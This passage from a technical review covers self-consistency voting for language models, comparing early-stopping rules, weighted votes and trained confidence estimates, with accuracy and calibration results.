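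In theory, drawing votes at several temperatures makes the vote share converge to an answer's average probability across those temperatures, and reduces its sampling error. Suppose Jupiter's probability is 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 at five temperatures, which average to 0.74. One vote at each temperature gives a standard error of 0.171, compared with 0.196 for five votes that each have a 0.74 chance of being Jupiter. Testing this method on subsets requires a separate pool of answers for each temperature, with each subset containing one answer from every pool.

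### Stopping when the answers agree

Easy questions don't need 16 votes. Early-stopping self-consistency, or ESC, draws answers in small batches and stops when a whole batch agrees. Adaptive self-consistency, or ASC, checks after every answer whether the leader is far enough ahead. Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, compared these rules with their own, which also uses the model's confidence in each answer. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on five reasoning tests, with at most 16 answers per question:

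| Method | Average calls | Average accuracy | Calls on GPQA | Accuracy on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vote | 16.0 | 73.0% | 16.0 | 50.0% |
| ESC, batches of four | 9.1 | 72.5% | 12.9 | 48.0% |
| ASC | 8.6 | 72.6% | 12.4 | 48.1% |
| DSC, which ranks questions by difficulty first | 5.2 | 71.0% | 6.7 | 46.4% |
| CGES | 6.7 | 72.5% | 12.4 | 47.9% |

The savings are large except on GPQA, where the answers agree less. Early stopping may not explain all of the lost accuracy there. ESC with batches of eight also scored 48.0% on GPQA while using 15.2 calls. If eight answers agree, eight more can at most produce a tie, so stopping early could hardly have changed the result. A difference in how the methods handle ties or unreadable answers is a more likely cause.

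CGES cut the average time per question from 46 seconds to 24 when the model generated one answer at a time. A fixed vote may still finish sooner on suitable hardware, because it can generate all 16 answers in parallel and the adaptive methods can't.

Stopping on agreement also raises the reported vote share. For example, if a model gives each of two answers half the time, a rule that stops after three samples if they all agree, and otherwise continues to ten, will stop early a quarter of the time and report a share of 1. The average reported share is 0.71, compared with 0.62 for a fixed ten samples and 0.50 in the limit of unlimited samples. The rule saves an average of only 1.75 calls per question.

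Calibrating on vote counts instead of vote shares fixes this. A curve fitted to shares alone would give three votes out of three the same probability of being right as ten out of ten. Counts also work when the number of samples varies, because the stopping rule depends only on the votes already drawn. Three out of three is therefore the same evidence whether or not the plan was to stop there. In the example with density 2q, the leading answer is then right with probability 4/5 under either plan.

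CGES has a different weakness. It treats each repeat of an answer as independent evidence that the answer is correct, and multiplies that evidence together. With four candidate answers, two matching ones at 90% confidence give a combined confidence of 99.6%. Aghazadeh and colleagues prove that the combined confidence is a valid probability if the individual confidences are calibrated and errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. They also prove that if a wrong answer gets more confidence-weighted support than the right one, the right answer's score goes to zero as more samples are drawn.

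Other stopping rules come with guarantees about the vote. The method in *CITE* (2026) limits the chance of wrongly certifying an answer as the model's most likely one, no matter when the user stops sampling. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a related rule that certifies an absolute majority. Neither rule guarantees that the certified answer is correct.

Weighting the votes also reduces the number needed. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence in its own answer as 0 or 1, and weighted each answer's vote by the probability the model gave to 1. Ten weighted answers were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones, a 46% reduction, and the rating added only about 20 tokens per answer. The best-calibrated confidence score they tried gave the smallest reduction, 10%. A score that gives 0.95 to every answer on easy questions and 0.05 to every answer on hard ones can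 be perfectly calibrated, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

### Learning the vote share in advance

Sampling can be done before deployment, to train a model to estimate its confidence directly. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to 2,000 training questions from each of nine datasets. They computed each answer's share of the vote, weighting each vote by the model's own confidence in it. They then trained the model to give that share as its probability of "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. At test time, getting the confidence estimate takes about as much computation as generating ten extra tokens.

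ECE fell in all 18 combinations of three small models and six question sets. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.137 to 0.038 on GSM8K and from 0.279 to 0.097 on an object-counting task absent from the training data. AUROC fell in five of the 18 cases. The training also included the model's own high-confidence solutions, and accuracy usually rose, so the confidence target was not the only change.

Better calibration improved voting accuracy only slightly. With a budget of 16 answers on MathQA, a set of maths problems, weighting the votes by the trained model's confidence raised Llama's accuracy from 81.0% to 83.6%, while weighting the same answers by the untrained model's confidence raised it to 83.4%.

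The method needs no graded answers, which saves work but limits what it can learn. If the model gives the same wrong answer in nearly every sample, the training target for that answer is close to 1. Uncertainty Distillation avoids this by using graded answers to convert sample frequencies to accuracies.

Yang and colleagues trained a linear formula to predict μ from the model's internal activations as it processes the question. This takes less compute than generating one token. The formula had a better Brier score against μ than vote shares from 20 full answers in nine of 21 combinations of model and question set. On GPQA, Olmo-3-7B scored 0.107 with the formula and 0.208 with the vote share (lower is better). On GSM8K, the vote share was better, at 0.026 against 0.036.

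Preparing the training labels took 100 answers per question, but ten worked about as well in the two collections where that number was tried. The formula transfers poorly to other subjects. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, Olmo's version had a Brier score of 0.604 when trained on GSM8K and 0.013 when trained on questions similar to SimpleQA's. Vote shares, which need no training, scored 0.114 with 20 answers.
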